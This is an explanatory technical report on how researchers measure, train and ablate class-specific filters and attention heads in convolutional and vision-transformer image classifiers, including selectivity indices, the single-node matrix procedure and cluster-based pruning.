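# Class-specific filters and attention projections in image classifiers: finding them, training them and switching them off

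## Filters, attention projections and the idea of a class-specific part

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and scores every class on a fixed list, such as "plane", "cat" and "truck". It computes these scores using hundreds or thousands of small units. Some units respond mainly to pictures of one class or a few, and researchers call these class-specific. In a convolutional network, the unit is usually a filter, a small block of weights that the network slides across the image. In a vision transformer, the other common design, it is an attention head or one output of the attention projections, the matrices that feed the heads and mix their results. In this report, "part" means any of these units, or anything else inside the network that one can measure or remove on its own.

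People look for class-specific parts in trained networks, train networks to have more of them, and switch them off so that a network stops recognising a class. All three depend on where the part is in the network and what happens to its output.

### A convolutional classifier, from pixels to scores

ResNet-20 is small enough to follow by hand. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed it for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. An image of a plane, for example, enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 16 filters, each with a 3 by 3 window of weights for each colour, 27 weights in all, learned in training. At every position in the image, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the 27 pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. These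 sums form a new 32 by 32 grid, the filter's activation map, with high numbers wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. A further step, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Papers often use "filter" or "channel" for both the weights and the map.

Later layers apply their filters to the previous layer's maps in the same way. The network twice halves the width and height of the maps and doubles the number of filters, so the 16 maps of 32 by 32 become 32 maps of 16 by 16 and then 64 maps of 8 by 8. Each window covers the results of earlier windows, so a late filter draws on a much larger area of the picture than an early one. An early filter can respond to an edge or a patch of colour, while a late filter can respond to something like a wing.

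The "residual" in the name refers to a shortcut around each pair of layers. If $x$ is the input to the pair and $F(x)$ is what the two layers compute, the output is $F(x) + x$, so the layers only have to learn a correction to $x$. Switching off a filter inside the pair therefore doesn't change what the shortcut carries past it.

After the last convolution the network averages each of the 64 maps into a single number, a step known as global average pooling. A final matrix of 64 by 10 weights then turns the 64 averages into ten scores, the logits. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the logit of class $c$ as

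$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the pooled activation of filter $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight from that filter to that class. (They leave out a constant term, which has little effect.) A last function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that add up to one. Say that one filter has a pooled activation of 2, with a weight of 0.5 to "plane" and −0.3 to "frog". It adds 1 to the plane logit and takes 0.6 off the frog logit. Because the logit is a plain sum, the effect of any last-layer filter on any class is there to read off, and the single-node matrix tabulates effects of this kind for one part at a time.

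Zhou and colleagues computed the same sum at each position, weighting the maps before pooling them, to show which parts of an image supported a class. For "barbell", it was the plates. In one photograph of a domed building, the round upper part supported "dome" and the flat lower part supported "palace". Filters in earlier layers cannot be interpreted this directly, because their outputs pass through more filters and ReLUs before reaching a logit.

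### A vision transformer, from patches to scores

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers without convolutions. They trained and tested these vision transformers on several datasets, including ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Their "Base" model cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3 colours), which a learned matrix maps to a token, also a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds information about the patch's position and puts an extra token, the class token, at the front. The class token corresponds to no patch and collects the information the classifier needs. The 197 tokens then go through 12 blocks, each with an attention stage and a feed-forward stage.

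Attention moves information between tokens. The Base model has 12 heads in each block, and every head has three projections of its own, matrices that turn each 768-number token into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. To update a given token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens. The better the match, the larger the weight. In symbols,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{64}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

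where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. If the class token's weights fall mostly on the patches that show a wing, then the head's output for the class token consists mostly of the values of those patches. Laid out as a grid, the weights form the head's attention map. They always add up to one, so more weight on one patch means less on the others, an effect that *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes as competition between tokens.

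The model next joins the 12 heads' outputs, of 64 numbers each, into 768 numbers again and multiplies them by another matrix, the output projection. This multiplication mixes numbers that each came from a single head, so every number in the result is a blend of all 12. The feed-forward stage then works on each token separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and shrinking it back to 768.

Both stages have a skip connection, which adds the stage's input to its output, as in a ResNet. Joseph calls this running sum the residual stream in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. Any one block's addition can be small compared with what was already in the stream. After the twelfth block, only the class token goes to the classifier, where a final weight matrix produces the logits.

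Work on class preference often uses a smaller relative of this model. Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, studied a compact transformer with seven blocks and four heads per block. They trained it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups of five related classes, and it reached an accuracy of 80.9%. It prepares its tokens with a convolutional layer and pools all of them at the end, whereas the Base model uses a class token. Each block has 768 query, key and value outputs, 256 outputs of the output projection, and 512 and then 256 outputs in the feed-forward stage, and one can measure the class preference of any of these outputs. Koresh and colleagues found that the signal on the skip connection in the seventh block was about eight times as large as the output of the projection.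 They call a logit an "output field".

### The basic terms

Class selectivity is how much more strongly a part responds to some classes than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, put a number on it:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the part's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over all other classes. A filter that averages 0.9 on planes and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Scores range from 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a filter that responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss informative parts, because a part that carries a little information about every class gets a low score.

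A class-specific part responds mainly to one class or a few. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, allow for more than one class because similar classes share features, so a filter can reasonably serve both "car" and "truck".

Liang and colleagues use the term filter-class entanglement for the usual situation, in which each filter serves many classes and each class uses many filters. A wheel filter, for instance, would help identify cars, trucks and buses, while the car class would also use filters for windows and roads. Some of this entanglement may come from the design of particular networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the seemingly arbitrary mixtures in the late layers of InceptionV1, an older image model, came mostly from fixable architectural problems,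 and that with ordinary improvements 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. This is a working hypothesis, and a neuron can be easy to interpret without being class-specific, as with the wheel filter that serves several classes.

Ablation means setting a part's output to zero or another fixed value to see what changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. When they zeroed four of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The four filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The effect also depends on the value chosen. Morcos and colleagues found that holding a part at its average activation did more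 damage than holding it at zero.

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a part's output. If a filter has a pooled activation of 2, a gate of 0.1 reduces it to 0.2, and a gate of 0 ablates the filter. Unlike an ablation, a gate can reduce the output partially, and training can adjust it. Liang and colleagues give every filter one gate per class and learn the values during training. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) puts gates on the attention heads of a vision transformer and penalizes open gates, which closed about two-thirds of the heads.

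### Responding, being needed and explaining

Three different claims about a filter are easily confused: that it responds to planes, that the network uses it to recognise planes, and that it caused the network to call a particular picture a plane. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Running labelled images through the network and recording the part's activity is enough to test whether it responds to a class. Testing whether the class needs the part requires an intervention, and the result can differ between two networks whose filters both respond to the class. Liang and colleagues removed the filters tied most closely to "plane" from two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The network trained with class-specific gates could no longer recognise planes, but the one with standard training still could. The comparison is a little loose because they picked the filters by gate value in the first network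 and by average activation in the second. Still, they plausibly explain the difference by saying that the remaining filters in the gated network respond mainly to other classes and cannot replace the missing ones.

High selectivity is a poor sign of importance. In Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. That damage was measured as the loss over all classes together, which can hide effects on individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined classes separately and found that most filters contribute mainly to a subset of them. However, Leavitt and Morcos note in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), in a review of earlier ablation work, that the class harmed by removing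 a filter need not be the one the filter prefers.

Leavitt and Morcos also explain that removing one filter may change almost nothing even when the information it carries is vital, because other filters can carry the same information. Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective filters in the first place, so they added a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when selectivity fell nearly to zero. So a network can recognise classes well with hardly any class-specific filters. The timing of the penalty may matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that a penalty applied from the start of training hurt performance significantly, while one that began at the fifth pass through the data made no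 substantial difference.

Explaining a decision also requires knowing what the part detects and what it contributed to the logit for that image. For example, a filter might respond to planes because planes usually have blue sky behind them. The network may well need that filter to recognise planes, yet "the filter detected a plane" would be a false account of the decision. Class-specific parts have no obvious advantage for explanation. Bau and colleagues found that the filters matching human concepts best were those important to many classes, and that filters important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret.

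An explanation that holds for one image may also fail on another. Joseph overwrote the output of a single attention head for the class token, and the prediction flipped from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This is strong evidence about that picture, but Joseph leaves open whether the head plays the same role in other pictures with both a cat and a dog. It may not, since Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, observe that the behaviour of a language model's head across all kinds of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. More fundamentally, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many interpretability methods, including some causal ones, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing any explanation against explicit alternatives.

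### Why people want class-specific parts

How much of this evidence researchers need depends on their purpose. Liang and colleagues want networks that people can understand, and mention self-driving cars and medical images as settings where people have to trust the result. For that purpose, they need evidence for the full claim about explanation.

The owner of a trained network may want it to stop recognising a class. Switching off parts of the network removes the class only if the class depends on those parts. If other classes depend on them too, those classes also lose accuracy, which is called collateral loss.

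Reusing only part of a model is so far mostly a hope. Researchers usually keep nearly the whole network and replace the final classifier with one trained for the new classes, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues do. If each class had its own filters or heads, one could in principle carry over only those the new task requires.

Pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs, requires the least evidence that a part is class-specific. Koresh and colleagues measured which classes each part of their transformer's seventh block responded to most strongly, then kept a connection between two parts only if they had at least one class in common. This cut the weights in the block's four main matrices from about 524,000 to about 93,000. After a few more passes of training, accuracy returned to 80.9%. Measuring responses was enough because retraining can make up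 for connections that the rule removed by mistake.

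## Measuring which classes a convolutional filter responds to

Averaging a filter's activations by class is the least compute-intensive way to measure which classes it responds to. Other methods require more computation or an extra round of training, and they measure slightly different things.

### The class selectivity index

To compute a filter's class selectivity index, one averages its activation map over all positions to get one number per image, then averages those numbers over the images of each class. The index is the difference between the highest class average and the mean of the other class averages, divided by the sum of those two values. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a filter that never activates scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero. A single pass through the images gives the index for every filter in the network. Morcos and colleagues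 found that the index rises with depth in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and in one trained on ImageNet.

An average doesn't show how the activations are spread over the images. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with made-up data for ten classes of 100 images. A unit that responds to only one of the 1,000 images gets a perfect score of 1. A unit that responds strongly to every image, but slightly more to one class, scores only 0.06, even though its strongest activations all come from that class.

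Real networks have similar problems. Gale and colleagues examined AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and found a neuron in one of its later layers that scored 0.92 for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs. But 72 of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch images did not activate it at all, and at the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, about 99% of the images above it showed something else. That percentage exaggerates the problem because Monarchs made up fewer than 0.2% of the images, so even a small share of the rest outnumbers them. Still, "Monarch detector" would be a poor description of this neuron.

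The index also gives only the top class, and the runner-up is often close behind. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the average score was 0.491 for the top class and 0.464 for the second. One neuron in a later layer scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". The whole list of class averages is therefore worth keeping. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. Amplifying it to strengthen "cat" would strengthen "dog" more. When the study's system used only filters whose top class was the target, its success rate in such manipulations rose from 58.9% to 76.3%.

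One can also count how often a part activates, regardless of how strongly. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, takes the share of each class's samples that activate a neuron and computes the entropy of these shares across classes. Entropy is low when a few classes account for most of the activity. The procedure also drops the least active neurons and keeps those that activate often for their class, which helps because a unit that responds to a single image would look perfectly class-specific by entropy alone.

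### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a filter's activation $A$ reduces uncertainty about the class $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

In practice one sorts the activations into bins and counts how often each class falls into each bin. The result is zero if the activation is unrelated to the class.

With ten equally common classes, a filter that is on for planes and off for everything else has a selectivity of 1, and its mutual information with the class is 0.47 bits. A second filter that is on for planes and four other classes, and off for the other five, has a selectivity of only 0.38. But it provides 1 bit, because knowing whether it is on halves the number of possible classes. If the question is only whether the image shows a plane, $Y$ can be replaced with "plane or not". The first filter then still provides 0.47 bits, while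 the second provides only 0.11.

Selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalisation, which keeps each filter's outputs in a steady range during training. Batch normalisation lowered the filters' selectivity and raised their mutual information, so it seems to favour filters that carry some information about many classes.

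Estimating mutual information requires the distribution of activations as well as their mean, and the estimate is too high when there are few images and many bins. Mutual information is also no better than selectivity as a guide to a filter's importance. Morcos and colleagues found that it was generally a poor predictor of how much damage removing a filter would do. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) suggests one reason. The neurons with the least mutual information were mostly in the first layer, where they extracted general features that the next layer combined into class-specific ones. Later layers therefore depend on neurons that carry little information about the class on their own.

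### Class accuracy lost without the filter

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, remove a filter and measure how much accuracy each class loses. For filter $i$ in layer $L$ and class $c$,

$$\mathrm{CAR}^c(i,L) = \text{accuracy on } c \text{ with the filter} - \text{accuracy on } c \text{ without it}$$

CAR stands for classification accuracy reduction. A negative value means that the network classifies the class more accurately without the filter. This measure takes much more computation than an average, since every filter requires its own pass through the test images, and AlexNet's fifth layer alone has 256 filters.

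Abbasi-Asl and Yu examined three of the most important filters in that layer. For one of them, the classes that lost the most accuracy included "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl", and the image patches that activated it most showed smooth elliptical curves. Another mattered most to classes with an insect's or a bird's head, and the third to long objects such as oboes and banjos. They judged the match between patches and classes by eye, on three chosen filters. The values for single classes may also be noisy, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

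Unlike the selectivity index and mutual information, this measure tests whether the network needs a filter. Like any test that removes a single filter, though, it can miss one whose role another filter can fill. Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, and accuracy was still about 54%, compared with 57% for the full network. They grouped the filters by the patterns they responded to, and the pruning tended to leave at least one filter in each group.

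### The single-node procedure

The physicist Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University measures a filter by the logits it can produce alone. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure on VGG-16 in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output has a weight for every input. On CIFAR-10, the procedure works as follows.

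1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Cut it after a chosen layer and freeze everything up to the cut. After layer 13, each of the 512 filters gives one number per image. After layer 10, each of the 512 filters gives a 2 by 2 grid, so there are 2,048 numbers.
3. Connect these numbers directly to ten new outputs and train only the new weights.
4. Set all the new weights to zero except those from one filter.
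5. Run the 10,000 test images through the network and average the ten logits separately for each input label. This gives the single-node matrix, a 10 by 10 table with input labels as rows and output classes as columns.
6. Divide the table by its largest entry. Replace entries above a threshold, usually 0.3, with 1 and all others with 0.
7. Look for clusters, sets of labels for which every combination of row and column contains a 1. Reorder the table so that each cluster forms a square block on the diagonal. Any 1 outside the blocks counts as noise.

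One filter in layer 13 had nine entries above the threshold, and they formed a single block for labels 1, 5 and 8. Images with any of these three labels produced high logits for all three classes. A filter in layer 10 had two clusters of three labels, two clusters of one label and six noise entries.

The new output layer has no biases, the constants a classifier normally adds to each logit, because they would outweigh the contribution of a single filter. Leaving them out did not change the accuracy. The search for clusters runs down the diagonal and adds labels one by one, so a different label order can give different clusters, although Tzach and colleagues report that this happens very rarely.

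### Counting signal and noise

Many filters with overlapping clusters can together identify a class, although a single filter with a cluster of three labels cannot. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (Meir, Tzach and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for this in terms of the number of filters $N_f$, the number of labels $N_l$, the average number of clusters per filter $N_c$, the average number of labels per cluster $C_s$ and the average number of noise entries per filter $n$.

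The signal is the number of times a label appears in the clusters of a layer, assuming that all labels appear equally often:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{C_s N_c N_f}{N_l}$$

The noise inside clusters is the number of times any one other label appears in those same clusters:

$$\text{noise}_I = \frac{C_s - 1}{N_l - 1}\cdot \text{signal}$$

The noise outside clusters is the number of filters, on average, that have a noise entry at any given place in the table:

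$$\text{noise}_E = \frac{n N_f}{N_l^2}$$

In layer 13 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, nearly every filter has one cluster, usually of three labels. The 512 filters therefore have about 512 × 3 = 1,536 labels in their clusters, counting repeats, so each of the ten labels appears in about 150 clusters. A count of one trained network confirmed that the labels were spread roughly evenly. When the input is an image of a plane, the filters with "plane" in their cluster respond. If each of these 150 filters adds one unit to the plane logit, the total is 150. They also add one unit to each of the two other labels in their clusters, which makes 300 units shared among nine labels, or about 33 each.

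So the correct class gets about 150 and every other class about 33, a ratio of 4.5. Tzach and colleagues put the true ratio above 5, because filters give slightly negative logits, on average, to classes outside their cluster. Noise outside the clusters adds only about 8, according to the formula with 1.5 noise entries per filter. These are averages, and single images can differ from them considerably, which is one reason the network still misclassifies 6% of the images.

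### Depth, architecture and number of labels

Tzach and colleagues applied the procedure after each of VGG-16's five pooling steps, where the network shrinks its maps. Meir and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of the new output layer trained at each cut.

| Dataset | Layer | Accuracy | Clusters per filter | Labels per cluster | Noise entries per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
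| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 72.5% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 85.2% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 93.1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 94% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 35.2% | 5.8 | 3.2 | 987.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 43.9% | 5.1 | 2.8 | 552.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 57.7% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 117.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.2% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 74.5% | 1.7 | 7.7 | 277.1 |

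On CIFAR-10, noise falls from each pooling step to the next, though it can rise between them, as it does in layers 8 and 11. Kanter's group regards the fall in noise as the mechanism behind successful deep learning.

The last row of the table doesn't fit that view well. Between layers 10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, noise grows 17-fold and the ratio of signal to outside noise drops from about 32 to about 5, yet accuracy barely changes. Meir and colleagues explain that layers 11 to 13 are redundant for such small images because a filter in layer 10 already covers the whole picture. That may be why accuracy stops improving, but the results also mean that a network can classify about as well with much noisier filters.

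Comparisons between architectures are mixed too. VGG-6, a shallower relative, has 3.1 noise entries per filter in its last convolutional layer and reaches 92% on CIFAR-10. AVGG-16, a version with different pooling, has 1.1 and reaches 95.5%. VGG-16 falls between them on both measures, so among these three networks less noise goes with higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, the more modern EfficientNet-B0 reaches 86.7% with 31.6 noise entries per filter in its final stage, about twice as many as layer 10 of VGG-16. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that signal-to-noise ratios alone don't show which of two architectures is more accurate.

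Clusters stay small as the number of labels grows. With only three CIFAR-10 labels, almost every cluster in VGG-16's last convolutional layer contains a single label, and noise is close to zero. In the final stage of EfficientNet-B0, the average cluster has 1.6 labels when the network distinguishes 10 classes, 3 when it distinguishes 100 and 4.4 on ImageNet, with 1,000. Each ImageNet filter has more clusters, 3.5 on average, and about 1,060 noise entries, which is only 0.1% of a table with a million cells. (For lack of computing power, Meir and colleagues trained the ImageNet output layers on just 40,000 images.)

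A layer also needs enough filters to cover all the labels. EfficientNet-B0's third stage has 24 filters. On ImageNet, about 500 of the 1,000 labels appeared in none of their clusters, and an output layer trained on that stage's output was right only 6.5% of the time.

### Pruning by clusters

If a filter's clusters capture what it contributes, its connections to classes outside them should be unnecessary. Meir and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 cut after layer 10 and given a new output layer. They kept a weight from a filter to an output class only if the class was in one of the filter's clusters, which removed about 95% of the output layer's 204,800 weights. After about ten more passes through the data, accuracy returned to 75.2%.

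In *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025) pruned the connections between convolutional layers as Koresh and colleagues did in their transformer, keeping only those between filters whose clusters share a label. They used VGG-11, a version of VGG-16 with ten convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which reaches 76% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pruning removed half of the connections into layer 6, 90% of those into layers 9 and 10, and 95% of those into the output. Accuracy fell to 75.8% and returned to 76% after brief retraining. The pruned network needs about 31% fewer arithmetic operations.

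Random pruning did far worse. Removing the same share of filter-to-filter connections at random cut accuracy to 1%, no better than guessing, and retraining raised it only to 61%. Removing individual weights at random gave 68%. The clusters clearly carry information about which connections matter. But these experiments compare the rule only with random pruning, so a simpler rule, such as keeping the largest weights, might do as well.

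In another experiment in the same study, Tzach and colleagues gave each filter an arbitrary set of labels before training, removed the connections between filters with no label in common, and trained the network in that form. It reached 75.7%. The arbitrary labels removed fewer connections in most layers, between 23% and 55%, but the result shows that a network can adapt to clusters chosen before training. Successful pruning therefore does not prove that the clusters found after ordinary training were the only ones that would have worked.

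### What a cluster means when a filter gives one number

After layer 13, each filter gives a single number per image. Call it $a$. With all other filters silenced, the logit for class $j$ is $w_j a$, where $w_j$ is the filter's weight to that class. Averaging over all images with label $i$ gives

$$M_{ij} = m_i\, w_j$$

where $m_i$ is the filter's mean activation for label $i$. The whole table of 100 entries is thus the product of two lists of ten numbers, mean activation by label and weight by output class. Every row is the list of weights, multiplied by a different number.

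This explains a result that Tzach and colleagues present as a puzzle in their 2023 study. When they classified images using single filters from layer 13, each filter gave the same class for every image. A single filter supplies only one number per image, and a stronger activation scales all the logits by the same factor, so the class with the largest weight always has the largest logit.

A cluster in such a table is a set of labels that activate the filter strongly and also have large positive weights from it. Suppose that a filter's mean activations, scaled so that the largest is 1, are 1.0 for planes, 0.8 for ships, 0.6 for birds and 0.1 for everything else. Its scaled weights are 1.0 to "plane", 0.9 to "ship", 0.4 to "bird" and negative to the rest. The relevant corner of the table is then:

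| Input label | plane | ship | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| plane | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| ship | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| bird | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

At a threshold of 0.3, planes and ships form a cluster. Birds are excluded because their diagonal entry is 0.24, and the other four entries in the bird row and column count as noise. At a threshold of 0.2, all three labels form a cluster and the noise disappears. The noise at 0.3 arises because birds activate the filter fairly strongly, but the output layer makes little use of it for birds.

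The product also makes it likely that a filter will have only one cluster. Two labels that both pass the threshold on the diagonal can end up in separate clusters only if one activates the filter more while the other has the larger weight. This does happen on CIFAR-100, where filters in layer 13 average 1.7 clusters. But much of the single-cluster result on CIFAR-10 may come from the arithmetic, although Tzach and colleagues treat it as something networks learn and suggest that it is hard for networks to build several clusters while keeping noise low. In layer 10, each filter gives four numbers, so the table is a sum of four such products and separate clusters can form more easily. The drop from 3.2 clusters per filter to one may therefore partly reflect the size of the maps.

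For a filter of this kind, the two lists are more informative than the clusters. The first list holds the class averages used to compute the selectivity index. The second shows which classes the output layer uses the filter for, which the index does not measure.

### How much depends on the threshold and the new output layer

In the example above, a small change in the threshold altered the cluster, but averages over hundreds of filters are steadier. When Tzach and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10, layer 13 still had a single cluster and about 1.5 noise entries per filter. The 2025 study reports similar patterns for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6.

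Very high thresholds change what the procedure measures. For VGG-16's fully connected layers, the 2025 study used a threshold of 0.98, which left one label per neuron and made it possible to remove 99% of the roughly 16 million weights between two layers without losing accuracy. About 600 neurons in one layer and 1,000 in the next, out of 4,096 in each, had no diagonal entry above the threshold. Tzach and colleagues call these noise nodes and could remove them without losing accuracy. Since each neuron gives one number, the product rule applies, and the noise nodes are neurons whose most activating label is not the class with the largest weight.

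A high threshold can also make the signal-to-noise ratio misleadingly high. In their transformer, Koresh and colleagues found that noise entries disappear faster than diagonal ones as the threshold rises. The average ratio therefore grows without limit, even as some labels disappear from the clusters. They recommend looking at the label that appears least often, whose ratio was best at a threshold of about 0.3 in the last block and 0.15 in the block before it.

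Dividing each table by its own largest entry causes a different problem, because a filter with tiny logits then counts as much as one with large logits. Meir and colleagues checked this for layer 10 on CIFAR-100 by summing the actual logits instead of ones and zeros. This gave a ratio of signal to total noise of about 31, compared with 21 for the sum of ones and zeros, so the conclusion holds there. Both figures exclude entries below the threshold.

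The new output layer is a more plausible source of error. A filter in layer 7 of VGG-16 normally feeds six more convolutional layers, which the procedure replaces with a single matrix of weights. The table therefore shows what a simple classifier can get out of the filter, which may differ from what the network does with it. If two filters carry the same information, training can also give the weight to either one or split it between them, which changes their clusters. Koresh and colleagues found that their clusters also depended on whether the new classifier's input included the skip connection.

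The CNN studies average their results over several trained networks, usually three to five. This makes the averages less noisy but does not show whether a particular filter would stay in the same cluster if the output layer were retrained. Testing this by retraining that layer from several random starting points would take little compute. The problem does not arise for filters in the last layer of a network like ResNet-20, where one matrix already turns pooled activations into logits, because one can use that matrix's weights.

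## Measuring class preference in attention heads and projections

The main evidence that attention heads prefer particular classes comes from Koresh and colleagues in Kanter's group, who applied the group's single-node procedure to their compact transformer for CIFAR-100. At each cut they trained a new classifier, which first pools an image's 256 tokens into one. Each output therefore gives a single number per image and has its own 100 by 100 single-node matrix.

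### Queries, keys, values and the output projection

The table gives averages for five places in the seventh block, which is the last. The threshold was 0.35 for the queries, keys, values and hidden feed-forward layer, and 0.3 elsewhere.

| Place in block 7 | Outputs | Accuracy | Clusters per output | Labels per cluster | Labels in clusters, per output | Noise entries per output | Signal-to-noise ratio |
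|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 768 | 79.7% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 202 | 1.8 |
| Heads, before the output projection | 256 | 78.3% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 137 | 3.0 |
| After the output projection | 256 | 80.4% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 367 | 2.8 |
| Hidden feed-forward layer | 512 | 79.7% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 80 | 2.7 |
| End of the block | 256 | 81.1% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 417 | 3.3 |

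At the end of the block, each of the 256 outputs has an average of 14.6 labels in its clusters. That makes about 3,740 appearances across the 100 labels, so the signal is 37.4 appearances per label. The noise is about 11.4, the sum of about 10.7 from noise entries outside the clusters (417 × 256 / 10,000) and about 0.7 from other labels inside the clusters. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 3.3. Koresh and colleagues published this ratio only for the ends of blocks, and the other ratios in the table come from applying the same formula to their averages.

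The queries, keys and values have the lowest ratio. Queries and keys only determine where a head attends and never reach the logits directly, so there is little reason to expect them to correspond to classes. The published average combines all 768 outputs, so it doesn't show whether the values alone have a higher ratio.

Because each output gives one number, its matrix is again the product of two lists, the mean activations by label and the weights by class. But in a transformer, most outputs can be negative. An output that is strongly negative for tractors and has a negative weight to "tractor" raises the tractor logit, just as a positive output with a positive weight would. The same output can therefore support "rose" when it is positive and "tractor" when it is negative, and those two labels can't share a cluster. This may explain part of the difference between the rows. The hidden feed-forward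 layer, where an activation function removes nearly all negative values, has only 1.5 clusters per output, compared with 4.6 for the outputs after the projection.

The ratio rises from 1.7 after the first block to 3.3 after the seventh, and Koresh and colleagues regard this rise as the basis of the network's success. But the ratio doesn't follow accuracy very closely. Between blocks 3 and 6, accuracy climbs from 66.7% to 79.7% while the ratio rises only from 2.1 to 2.3. The ratio then jumps in block 7, where accuracy gains 1.4 percentage points.

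The skip connection also strongly affects these figures. Its signal is so much larger than the projection's own output that the clusters found after the projection mostly reflect what was already in the residual stream. When Koresh and colleagues left out the skip connection at the end of block 7, the labels in clusters fell from about 15 to 8 per output and the noise entries fell from 417 to 326, which lowered the ratio to about 2.5.

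### Assigning labels to heads

Each of the four heads has 64 outputs, which stay separate from those of the other heads until the output projection mixes them. Koresh and colleagues counted how often each label appeared in the clusters of a head's 64 outputs. They assigned a label to a head if its count there was at least twice its count in any other head. For example, a label with counts of 8, 3, 2 and 1 across the four heads would go to the first head, but a label with counts of 8, 5, 2 and 1 would go to none.

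Of the 100 labels, 74 met this criterion in block 7, and the four heads received 23, 15, 15 and 21 of them. Setting the required ratio anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 still gives about 70 labels. Koresh and colleagues also classified test images with one head at a time, and each head consistently classified its assigned labels more accurately than the other three heads did.

In block 6 only 39 labels met the criterion. One head had 26 of them (the study's text gives 23, but only 26 fits the total), and the others had 4, 5 and 4. Koresh and colleagues call the division "spontaneous symmetry breaking", a physics term for a system settling into one of several equivalent states when nothing external determines which. The heads differ at first only in their random initial weights, and the training objective doesn't assign labels to particular heads. Another training run would presumably divide the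 labels differently.

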